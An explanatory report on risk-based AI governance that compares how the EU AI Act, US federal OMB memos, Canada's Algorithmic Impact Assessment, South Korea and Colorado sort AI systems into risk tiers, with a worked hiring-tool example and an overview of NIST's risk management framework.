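# Risk-based AI governance and how organisations assess harm in practice

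## Risk-based governance and the words it uses

Risk-based AI governance is a way of regulating and managing artificial intelligence in which an organisation's duties grow with the harm its AI system could do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight, but requires almost nothing of a company that sells a spam filter. Governments apply the same idea to their own use of AI, and companies apply it in internal reviews. In each of these settings, someone has to assess how much harm a system could do, and very often it is the organisation that built the system or wants to use it.

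Black and Baldwin (2010) point out in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* that regulators cannot enforce every rule in every firm all the time, so they have always picked some firms and left others alone. A risk-based framework makes that choice explicit and gives a reason for it. The OECD's *Risk and Regulatory Policy* adds that removing every risk is impossible and would not necessarily be in citizens' interest anyway.

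### Before AI: workplaces, food, pollution and banks

Part of the idea of risk-based governance predates the term. *Mobilizing risk* (Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues, 2015) traces it in British workplace safety law to a 1972 review by Lord Robens, the chair of the National Coal Board. Until then, factories had to follow many detailed rules. A powered woodworking saw, for example, needed several guards even if it was a museum exhibit behind a fence. A 1974 Act replaced these rules with a general duty to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Judges had already ruled in a 1949 mining case that this phrase allows an employer to stop adding precautions once their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

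Risk assessment became general British policy after Philip Hampton's review for the Treasury. In *Reducing administrative burdens*, Hampton (2005) looked at 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which made more than three million inspections a year, and found that many of the visits went to the wrong places. Environment Agency inspectors visited one pet cemetery eight times a year. In 2002–03, local trading standards officers made over 71,000 inspections of low-risk premises and 35,000 of high-risk ones, while about 40% of high-risk premises received no visit.

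Hampton's remedy was to base all regulatory activity on risk assessment. Regulators would visit low-risk businesses less and ask them for less paperwork, whether the risk was low because the work was safe or because the business managed it well. They would spend the saving on advice. The Environment Agency had already tried something like this on waste sites, where its inspections fell by a third, from 125,000 a year to 84,000. (That figure counts visits; it leaves open what happened to pollution.)

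The policy spread quickly. In the National Audit Office's *Effective inspection and enforcement* (2008), a review of the food regulator, officials called Hampton's report a cornerstone of the government's regulatory agenda. By 2010, according to Black and Baldwin, all UK regulators had a statutory duty to organise their work by risk. Abroad, Australia's banking supervisor based its system on the Canadian and British ones, and Portugal's environmental inspectorate combined an Irish model with a Dutch one.

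The best-known failure came later, in finance. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, judged that the bank Northern Rock had a very low probability of getting into trouble, but the bank went on to suffer the first British bank run in over a century. Professional Adviser's *FSA criticised over Northern Rock crisis* reports that members of Parliament attacked the regulator for reviewing the bank's finances only every three years, and that the regulator's chief executive admitted the judgement had been wrong.

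Evidence in the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009) suggests that the FSA's failures went beyond the team that supervised Northern Rock. Its chairman, Lord Turner, told the committee that his staff had competently supervised HBOS, another bank that failed, but had followed a mistaken philosophy. They had looked at banks one at a time and missed the danger building up across the financial system.

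Black and Baldwin, writing just after the crisis, still accepted the method but objected to treating it as arithmetic. A numerical score can hide the assessor's doubts, and somebody still has to choose which risks to count and how much failure to tolerate. In *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2016) later called those choices inescapably political.

Their 2010 article also shows how targeting the firm with the highest risk score can waste money. In its example, two imaginary firms, Scatterco and Millco, pose 90 and 80 units of risk. Scatterco is disorganised and has many sites, so £5,000 of enforcement reduces its risk only to 70. The same £5,000 reduces Millco's risk to 20, three times the reduction, even though Millco had the lower score.

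### Regulating a risk, and regulating by risk

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) distinguishes "risk regulation", where a law exists because of a risk, from a risk-based approach, where a regulator uses risk scores to decide how strict to be. The paper notes that the AI Act combines the two.

In British food safety, a seller's legal duty stays the same however small the risk, but the frequency of inspection depends on risk. Selling food that is injurious to health has been an offence since 1872. As Demeritt and colleagues explain, food law has no "reasonably practicable" clause, so a seller cannot plead that making the food safer would have cost too much. In the late 1980s, councils began using risk scores to decide how often to inspect. In workplace safety, both the employer's duty and the frequency of inspection depend on risk.

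AI law uses the scores at an earlier stage. Hampton was mainly concerned with how much effort a regulator should spend on a business whose legal duties were already fixed. Under the AI Act, a system's classification determines which duties the business has, so more depends on it.

The business also does much of the sorting itself. Black and Baldwin describe a precedent in England and Ireland, where firms often carried out their own environmental risk assessments. Those assessments were highly quantitative and left less room for individual judgement. For AI, Gasiola and colleagues find that neither the Act's original impact assessment nor the European Commission's later guidelines give a specific method for calculating risk.

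### Harm, risk, taxonomy, tier

A *harm* is actual or potential damage to people, groups, property or the environment. A *risk* is the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, which is close to the wording of Article 3(2) of the AI Act. A *risk taxonomy* is an organised list of kinds of AI risk, with definitions. A *risk tier* is a class in a law or policy, such as "high-risk", that determines which duties apply to a system.

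If a biased program turns down a qualified job applicant, the lost job is a harm. The risk is the chance that the program will do the same to the next applicant, combined with how serious the loss would be for her. "Discrimination" is a category in a taxonomy, and "high-risk" is the tier EU law assigns to recruitment software.

The field uses the words "risk" and "harm" more loosely. In the opinion piece *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) criticise a Microsoft taxonomy for classing "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm and a Google DeepMind paper for using "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. They suspect that companies like talking about risk because it draws attention away from damage already done. They offer no evidence of this motive, and they define risks as negative impacts that "will" occur, which leaves out the uncertainty that makes something a risk. Their examples still matter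 in practice, because a missing fail-safe may never hurt anyone. If one company logs it as a harm and another logs only injuries, nobody can compare their records.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University uses "harm" only for negative impacts that have occurred and "hazard" for the possibility of future ones. It argues that developers can keep reducing hazards in their own component without making people safer, because much of the harm comes from how components, users and institutions interact.

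Taxonomies and tiers are the terms newcomers most easily confuse, because both seem to measure how dangerous a system is. A chatbot that a company offers to adults for casual conversation, for example, could match many entries in a taxonomy, such as false information, leaks of private details, emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm. The Knight essay refers to reports of mental and physical harm to chatbot users, and to long conversations that gradually weaken a model's safety training.

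Yet casual conversation is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act's lowest tier is what Gasiola and colleagues call a residual category, covering every system that the other tiers leave out. Unless the chatbot does something that the Act bans outright, the company has few duties under the Act beyond telling users that they are talking to a machine. (The developer of the underlying general-purpose model has separate duties.) A program that helps judges interpret the law is high-risk by default, even if it would get fewer ticks. The tier depends mostly on what the system is for, not on how many entries are ticked.

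### From a list of risks to a checked assessment

Two kinds of organisation carry out most risk-based AI governance. A *developer* ("provider" in the AI Act) builds an AI system or model and supplies it. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its own work. A software house that sells a recruitment tool is a developer, and the supermarket that hires with it is a deployer. A bank that builds a tool for its own staff is both.

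Their work forms a chain of five steps, though organisations do not always take them in this order.

| Step | What it involves | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| List the risks | Work out what could go wrong, often with the help of a published taxonomy | The organisation picks the entries that apply |
| Sort the system | Place it in a tier | Lawmakers or policy-makers write the tiers; the organisation usually places its own system |
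| Rate the risks | Estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm | The organisation |
| Record and act | Write down the result, add safeguards, and decide whether the residual risk (what remains after the safeguards) is acceptable | The organisation |
| Check | Have someone review the work | Colleagues, an outside assessor or a regulator, and sometimes nobody |

*Risk assessment* is the part of risk-based governance in which an organisation identifies and rates the risks of one system and decides what to do about them.

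The organisation judges itself, at least in part, at every step before the last. Even where lawmakers have defined the risk classes, the criteria leave room for judgement. Gasiola and colleagues point to a provision that lets an organisation take its system out of the high-risk tier if it finds that the system poses no significant risk in its actual use. They expect organisations to favour lower tiers, which bring fewer duties, and they warn of "risk hacking", in which a company adjusts the measurements or the method until the system falls in the tier it wants. The result would be *under-classification*, where a system is placed in a lower tier than the rules call for. They argue from incentives and do not estimate how often this happens. But a mistake in classification matters more than a later one, because the law requires no further steps for a system in the lowest tier.

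The Knight essay finds that AI governance frameworks generally leave risk management to developers and deployers, though EU law requires an external evaluation of AI that serves as a safety component of a product. US federal agencies test their own systems, but their guidance recommends that the people who test a system not be the ones who built it.

Scholars disagree about whether relying on companies to assess their own risks is a defect. Some hold that it is the only realistic option, because companies have expertise and resources that governments lack. Critics answer that firms lack independence and that corporate routines tend to filter out the information about risk that regulators want. The Knight essay accepts that companies have the expertise but argues for involving outsiders, because firms cannot define on their own which risks matter to everyone else. The two camps are partly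 discussing different steps. A developer probably knows best how its model fails, but this gives it no special authority to decide how much failure the public should accept.

### What "consistent" could mean

A complaint that organisations assess risk inconsistently could be any of three complaints.

It could be about whether different assessors put the same system in the same tier. Researchers can measure this inter-rater agreement by giving several people the same case and comparing their answers.

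One question about risk-based governance could be whether organisations everywhere follow the same procedure. Hampton's survey of 63 national regulators tested this. It found that 36 used some form of risk assessment, and only 25 of those reduced their scrutiny of businesses that performed well.

Or it could be about *accuracy*, meaning whether the assessed risks match the harms that occur. Checking this takes longer, because someone has to wait for the outcomes and also look at the systems that seemed safe. Partly for this reason, Hampton wanted every inspection programme to include a few random visits.

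Black and Baldwin describe regulators struggling to let experienced staff use their judgement while keeping those judgements consistent. Central checks on consistency take up staff time and can make an agency slow to notice that the risks have changed.

Agreement between assessors and a consistent procedure don't guarantee accuracy either, as England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission, found. Its tool scored every hospital trust on about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times and staff flu vaccinations. Each indicator counted 0, 1 or 2, and the trust's score was its total as a percentage of the worst possible total. Two people running the tool on the same data would get the same number, and every trust went through the same calculation.

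Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring*, compared these scores with the ratings that teams of inspectors later gave in 103 inspections. When they split the trusts into high and low risk, the split matched the inspectors' verdict of good or poor 47.6% of the time. Calling every trust poor would have been right about 80% of the time. Inspectors gave a poor rating in 39 of the 50 high-risk cases and 43 of the 53 low-risk ones, a slightly higher share of the low-risk group. Of the 13 cases with the lowest rating, the tool had put only six in its top risk band. The comparison was not quite a test of whether the scores predicted harm, because an inspector's rating is also a judgement, and a hospital with a poor rating has not necessarily hurt more patients.

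## How laws sort AI systems by risk

The EU's AI Act sorts systems mostly according to a list of uses. US federal agencies ask how heavily a decision rests on a system's output. Canadian government departments answer a questionnaire and add up the points.

A hypothetical hiring tool with two versions illustrates the differences. The first, the organiser, reads incoming CVs, picks out degrees and past jobs, and files them in a searchable database for recruiters. The second, the ranker, also scores the applicants and lists the best matches first.

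### Practices the EU bans

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. Article 5 prohibits particular practices that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases, and recognising emotions in workplaces and schools. The eight original bans took effect in February 2025.

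A technology can be illegal in one setting and legal in another. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate this with emotion recognition. An employer may not use a system that infers emotions from workers' faces, except for medical or safety reasons. Outside work and education, the same system is normally high-risk. Both rules apply only to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which includes the way a person types but not the content of the text.

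In July 2026 the EU added bans on AI that produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts these as one ban, for a total of nine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits providers from selling a system intended for either purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

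Two image generators with the same abilities can now have different legal status if only one has adequate safeguards. For high-risk systems, however, providers must have safeguards because of the classification, and adding more does not change it.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways for a system to be high-risk. One is based on the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, which cover products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the legal requirements. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the Commission reads the assessment condition broadly, so it may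 cover more products than businesses had assumed.

The 2026 regulation narrowed this route. The European Union explains in the preamble that the old definition of "safety component" was unclear and risked making systems high-risk without good reason. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger someone. For example, a program that sends lifts to busy floors to shorten waiting times would normally not be a safety component, unless its failure could trap or injure passengers.

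Two other changes narrow the route further. A product that needs an outside assessment only because of a risk such as radio interference no longer meets the condition. Machinery has moved to its own safety law, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law, which must apply by August 2028.

The other route is Annex III, which names eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
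- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Annex III lists specific uses within each of these areas, and the European Commission treats the list as exhaustive, so a system can fall within an area without being high-risk. For example, the biometrics entry does not cover a system at an automated border gate that only compares a traveller's face with her passport photo. It would cover the system if it also compared her face with a criminal database.

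Small differences in purpose can affect whether a system is high-risk in other areas too. The law firm Wilson Sonsini highlights two examples from the draft. A system that predicts whether a particular person will become a crime victim is high-risk, but one that predicts crime in a location is not. Grading software is high-risk in a university but not in a language-learning app that leads to no qualification.

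The Commission can change Annex III without a new act of Parliament and the Council, though either can block the change. Article 7 lets it add a use that falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as those already listed. It cannot use this procedure to add a ninth area. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission must review the list every year.

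### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk tier if it meets any one of four conditions, which the Commission illustrates in the draft.

| Condition | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" |
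| (b) Improves the result of a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in finished work | Replaces the result with a substantially different one |
| (c) Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review | Checks completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposes outcomes for live cases |
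| (d) Performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Gives an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommends how to decide the case |

The conditions all exist because a system that does only these things does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Condition (c) allows the largest role, since a tool can prompt an official to reconsider a finished decision as long as a person then reviews the case properly.

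A system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people, regardless of the four conditions. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement about them.

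According to the European Commission, a provider cannot qualify for the exemption just by showing that its product is safe. Although the article refers to systems that pose no "significant risk of harm", the Commission does not treat this as a separate test, so the product must meet one of the four conditions. This leaves less room for the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues feared, since there is no risk score to adjust, but a provider could still describe its product's task in a convenient way.

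The provider classifies its own system. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. In 2026, the EU kept this registration duty but reduced the information providers must submit. National authorities can ask for the reasoning, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

### Transparency duties

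Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets lighter duties for some systems that can mislead people or analyse their emotions without their knowledge. Providers of chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, and disclose deepfakes.

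The law firm Cobalt notes that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026 and that the delay to the high-risk rules did not affect them. However, the 2026 regulation gave generative systems already on the market four more months to start marking their output.

A system can fall under more than one of the Commission's four risk levels, although the Commission draws them as a pyramid. For example, if a high-risk tool that ranks applicants also interviewed them by chat, its provider would have to meet both the high-risk rules and the transparency rules. Developers of general-purpose models, the large models on which many other products run, have separate duties that depend on what the model can do.

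### The hiring tool under the Act

Neither version of the tool does anything that Article 5 bans. However, Annex III covers AI intended for recruitment or selection, including tools that analyse and filter job applications, so the organiser needs the exemption.

The product probably qualifies for the exemption. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that recognises information in CVs and organises it in a searchable internal database. The draft exempts this system because its function is limited and has no material impact on who is selected. The draft calls the task "narrow procedural" but cites condition (d), which is for preparatory tasks, though the system would be exempt under either condition. The vendor still has to document its reasoning and register the product.

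Another example in the draft is a high-risk tool that ranks job applicants with scores, a "top 5" list or labels such as "high fit" and "low fit". Recruiters can override the rankings, but they are a primary input to the decision, and the tool could rank women or people with disabilities lower. Ranking people by how well they are likely to do the job would probably also count as profiling, in which case no exemption could apply.

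The draft's other recruitment examples show how small a change can move a tool between tiers.

| What the tool does | Where the draft puts it |
|---|---|
| Converts file formats and sorts degrees into standard categories | Probably exempt |
| Checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Exempt |
| Searches job sites and CV databases, then shortlists people who meet a recruiter's criteria | High-risk |
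| Writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen | Exempt |
| Chooses the required qualifications itself | High-risk |
| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, who alone sees the result | Outside Annex III |
| Recommends vacancies or candidates to an employment agency's staff | High-risk |
| Audits past hiring decisions using anonymised data | Exempt |
| Audits hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics | High-risk |

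The shortlisting tool is hard to tell apart from the organiser. A recruiter who searches the organiser's database for "five years' experience" and "Java" also gets a list of people who meet her criteria. The Commission presumably distinguishes a person running a search from a system identifying the candidates, but search products often combine the two. If the organiser sorts its results by relevance, it seems to be ranking applicants.

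### How a provider's wording changes the tier

The Act classifies a system by its *intended purpose*, the use its provider describes in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee is not part of the intended purpose. This gives providers considerable control over the system's tier, and the European Commission tries to limit that control in its draft.

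A company might sell a general office assistant that can summarise, sort and compare any documents. If the company presents it as suitable for every kind of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. Forbidding recruitment uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant comparing job applicants. To stay out of the high-risk tier, the company would have to state the limits clearly and keep to them in all its materials.

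A customer can also change a system's risk tier. If a supermarket takes an office assistant that was not high-risk and changes its intended purpose to ranking job applicants, the supermarket takes on the legal duties of a provider.

If a vendor sells the organiser and a scoring module as two systems that together influence hiring decisions, the European Commission would still treat them as one high-risk system. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to each other. The organiser keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence decisions about individual applicants.

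Adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the tool's risk tier, because the tool is still for recruitment. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the tool performs a procedural or preparatory task, or improves finished work.

### Later deadlines and unfinished guidance

The ranker's provider does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the EU adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

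The main reason was that the supporting work was late. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 for technical standards on high-risk AI. Providers that follow them are legally presumed to comply. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

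The delay could have effects that last beyond the new dates, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the cut-off date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

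Guidance on classification was late too. The European Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the original deadline, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg gives as 2 February. Wilson Sonsini counts over 130 pages of examples in the draft and concludes that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly.

The Commission's publication page has only the draft. The law firm Slaughter and May found no formal timeline for adoption, although the plan is to finish before the high-risk rules apply. Even a final version would not be binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's classification of the organiser and the ranker is therefore its current view, and a court could disagree.

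### The US test: how much rests on the output

The US federal government sorts the AI that its own agencies use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set the current rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. These rules do not cover private employers.

M-25-21 has one upper tier, *high-impact AI*. A use is high-impact if the system's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect can be on civil rights, access to employment or government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. The word "a" presumably means that a decision can have more than one principal basis.

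An agency official would apply the test in roughly this order:

1. Identify the decision or action that the output feeds into.
2. Ask whether that decision could significantly affect a person, an organisation or one of the protected interests.
3. Ask whether the output is a principal basis for it.
4. Check the memo's list of purposes that OMB presumes to be high-impact.

The list covers uses such as controlling safety-critical infrastructure and screening people for jobs. These uses are presumed to belong in the tier, but an agency can leave one out if it finds that the use does not meet the definition and documents the reasons. The agency therefore has to justify leaving a listed use out, whereas a use listed in Annex III is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

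The presumption may apply to the CV organiser because the tool is used in hiring. But a federal agency would have a good case for rebutting it, since how a database stores a CV is not a basis for deciding whom to hire.

The same ranking software may or may not be a principal basis for a decision, depending on how the agency uses it. If staff interview only the ten applicants at the top, the ranking is clearly a principal basis for rejecting everyone else. If two officers instead read and score every application before they see the ranking, and then use it only to look for applications they may have misjudged, the agency could argue that it is not a principal basis for any decision.

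EU law would treat the ranker as high-risk in both, because its provider classifies it before sale by the use it is sold for, and because the threshold is lower. The European Commission considers it enough that a recruitment tool "appreciably influences" the decision, which an output can do without being a principal basis for it.

If a use is high-impact, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system.

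An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB. Small, time-limited pilots can also go ahead without the full set of practices if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. Neither exception changes the system's tier, so a ranker under a waiver is still high-impact AI, but with fewer safeguards than the tier normally requires.

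M-25-21 replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), which OMB issued in 2024 under President Biden. The older memo already had the "principal basis" test, waivers and lists of presumed uses. It used two overlapping categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. For rights-impacting AI, agencies also had to look for unfair differences between groups, notify people whom a decision had harmed and, where practicable, let people opt out in favour of a human.

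The ranker would have been rights-impacting under M-24-10 and is high-impact under M-25-21, so its classification has barely changed. The agency's duties to applicants have changed more. The top tier no longer brings the same duties, which matters when comparing the number of systems in it before and after 2025.

### Canada's arithmetic

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019), issued by the Treasury Board, applies to federal departments that use technology to assist or replace the judgement of human decision-makers. A department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, and publish the result. More than 60 questions cover risk, and about 40 cover the steps the department has taken to reduce it.

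The risk questions cover the project, the algorithm, the type of decision, its effects and the data. A department has to state, for example, whether the decisions call for judgement or discretion, whether the algorithm is hard to explain, how long the effects would last and whether they are reversible. Answers that suggest more risk score more points.

The tool calculates two percentages. The raw impact score, *R*, is the department's risk points divided by the maximum possible. The mitigation score, *M*, is its mitigation points divided by their maximum. The final score, *S*, follows from them:

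- if *M* is below 80%, then *S* = *R*
- if *M* is 80% or more, then *S* = 0.85 × *R*

A final score of up to 25% gives Level I, 26–50% gives Level II, 51–75% gives Level III and anything higher gives Level IV. Levels I and II are for decisions whose impact is little or moderate and usually reversible. At Levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision. A Level IV system also needs the Treasury Board's approval.

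Suppose, with invented numbers, that a department wants to use the ranker for its own hiring and its answers earn 108 out of 200 risk points. *R* is 54%, which puts the tool in Level III. If the department scores 79% on mitigation, the final score stays at 54%, but one more percentage point, at 80%, reduces it to 0.85 × 54%, or 45.9%, and moves the ranker down to Level II.

The discount can lower a system by at most one level, and only if its raw score is a little above a boundary. A system can fall from Level III to Level II only if its raw score is below about 59%, because 0.85 × *R* = 50% when *R* = 58.8%. The corresponding limits are about 29% for falling to Level I and 88% for falling to Level III.

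Once a system drops to Level II, the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision. A department can therefore avoid this requirement, one of the most important safeguards, by documenting enough other safeguards.

The organiser may not need a score, since a tool that only files CVs hardly assists anyone's judgement. If the department filled in the questionnaire anyway, the organiser would get points for handling personal data but few for its effects on applicants, and would probably end up in Level I. Adding the ranking function would change the answers about discretion, explainability and effects. The vendor's advertising would make little difference, because the department answers for its own project.

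Adding up points lets low answers offset high ones, a weakness that England's hospital-scoring tool shared. A simple, easily explained formula that uses little data could gravely harm a few people and still receive a middling score, because it would get almost no points in the sections on algorithms and data. Annex III avoids this because one listed use is enough to put a system in the high-risk tier.

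### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places a system in its upper tier, "high-impact" AI, if it may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and is used in a listed area such as energy, health care, transport or public services. The list also includes judgements with a major effect on a person's rights, such as hiring and loan screening. A business must check in advance whether its system qualifies, and it can ask the science ministry to confirm. The ranker would very likely be high-impact, but the vendor could argue that the organiser's effect is too small.

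Colorado passed an act in 2024 that was closer to the US federal test but applied to private companies. It defined a high-risk system as one that makes a "consequential" decision, or is a substantial factor in making one, in fields such as employment, housing, lending and health care. It excluded systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, much as the EU does. Under that definition, the ranker would have been high-risk and the organiser probably would not. The legislature has since reopened the act, first postponing it in 2025, so the 2024 text shows how a state might design a high-risk tier but may not reflect companies' current obligations.

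### The case against fixed lists, and the reply

A fixed list will include some harmless systems and miss some harmful ones. The EU in effect conceded both points in a 2026 regulation. The regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component because the old one could cover systems that posed no danger, and it banned "nudification" apps, which the original Act had not prohibited by name. Those bans began to apply more than two years after the Act was published.

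The high-risk list still has other gaps, including casual conversation with a chatbot. The line between predicting crime victims and predicting crime locations is also hard to justify by harm alone, because a forecast that repeatedly sends police to one neighbourhood affects the people who live there, even if it identifies none of them.

The main argument for lists is that they are predictable. A provider can read Annex III before it writes any code, and a system's classification is meant to be the same in every EU country. Under the US test, a vendor cannot know its product's tier until it knows how an agency will use the output. A Canadian department may not know its system's level until it has finished the questionnaire, and a single answer can change the level if the score is near a boundary.

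That reply is convincing for clear cases, such as a spam filter, which is not on the list, or a tool that scores job applicants, which obviously is. It is much weaker for products in between, where the tier depends on how someone interprets phrases such as "narrow procedural task". Osborne Clarke warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

Even with examples, the European Commission's draft can leave a provider unsure whether a credit-scoring system is high-risk. The Commission says that sole traders count as natural persons in their commercial activity, which would put tools that score their credit in the high-risk tier. But it then gives the example of a credit-scoring system for the owner of a small business that is not a legal entity, and concludes that the system does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data.

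If the EU finds that the AI Act's list of high-risk uses has missed a harm, it can amend the list under Article 7, which is quicker than passing a new law. But it can only add uses within the eight existing areas, and it cannot use Article 7 to change the bans in Article 5. The EU therefore had to pass legislation to prohibit nudification apps.

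## How voluntary frameworks tell organisations to assess risk

A provider that knows its system's tier under the AI Act still has to estimate what harm the system could do, and the Act gives no specific method for this. Voluntary frameworks offer procedures that an organisation can follow whatever the tier. The best known come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and from two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC.

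Suppose an electricity supplier buys a chatbot from a vendor to answer questions on its website about bills, meter readings and payment plans. This makes the supplier a deployer.

### NIST's four functions

Congress asked for the US framework in a 2020 act, and NIST published it as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It divides risk management into four "functions", which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) details.

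| Function | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Laws, the organisation's values and its priorities | Policies, named roles, staff training, an inventory of AI systems |
| Map | The system's purpose, users and setting; past incidents; outside feedback | Possible impacts, with the likelihood and size of each; a risk tolerance; a first decision on whether to go ahead |
| Measure | The risks from the map function | Metrics, test results and a note of any risks left unmeasured |
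| Manage | The mapped and measured risks; the resources available | A decision to proceed or stop, a response to each priority risk, a record of residual risk, a monitoring plan |

Under *govern*, the supplier's executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, train the staff involved and plan what to do if a vendor's service fails. These arrangements cover all the supplier's AI systems, while the other functions usually deal with one system at a time.

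To *map* the chatbot, a team writes down what it is for, who will use it and how staff will oversee it. The team estimates the likelihood and size of each impact from evidence such as public incident reports and experience with similar chatbots. The team should then know enough to decide whether the supplier needs a chatbot at all, since a better search page might meet the same need.

The supplier then *measures* the risks, starting with the most significant. It might ask the chatbot 1,000 typical questions and count the false answers. NIST recommends that the tests resemble real use and that people other than the system's front-line developers take part in regular assessments.

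To *manage* a risk, the supplier can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. For example, it could stop the chatbot from discussing disconnections and send customers who ask about them to staff. It should also document the residual risk and give someone the job of switching the chatbot off if it stops working as intended.

The NIST framework has no risk tiers. One part of its map function is titled "categorization", but this only means describing the system, for instance as a classifier or a generative model. NIST says an organisation may choose the actions that suit its needs and resources rather than treat them as a checklist. Once it has a governance structure, it may carry out the functions in any order.

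NIST also leaves each organisation to choose its metrics, its thresholds and its *risk tolerance*, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. Where no law or industry guideline sets a tolerance, the organisation should define a "reasonable" one. NIST says development and deployment should stop if, for example, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, but the organisation itself judges whether it has reached that point.

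### The 12 risks of generative AI

In July 2024 NIST added a companion document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. It defines 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions for managing them.

1. CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
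2. Confabulation: false content that a system presents with confidence.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement of self-harm.
4. Data privacy: leaks or unauthorised use of personal data.
5. Environmental impacts of the computing power that models use.
6. Harmful bias or homogenisation: worse performance for some groups or languages, or outputs that are too uniform.
7. Human-AI configuration: people relying too much on a system, becoming emotionally entangled with it or being unduly averse to it.
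8. Information integrity: easier production of misinformation and of content that blurs fact and opinion.
9. Information security: easier hacking, and new openings for attacks on AI systems themselves.
10. Intellectual property: copying of protected work, or exposure of trade secrets.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent.
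12. Value chain and component integration: data or components from suppliers that nobody can trace or has properly vetted.

NIST acknowledges that the list mixes harms, such as a leak of customers' addresses, with their causes, such as a poorly vetted supplier. Pownall and Kanayama criticised Microsoft's taxonomy for the same reason. NIST also lets organisations tailor how they measure these risks and sets no level at which any of them becomes unacceptable.

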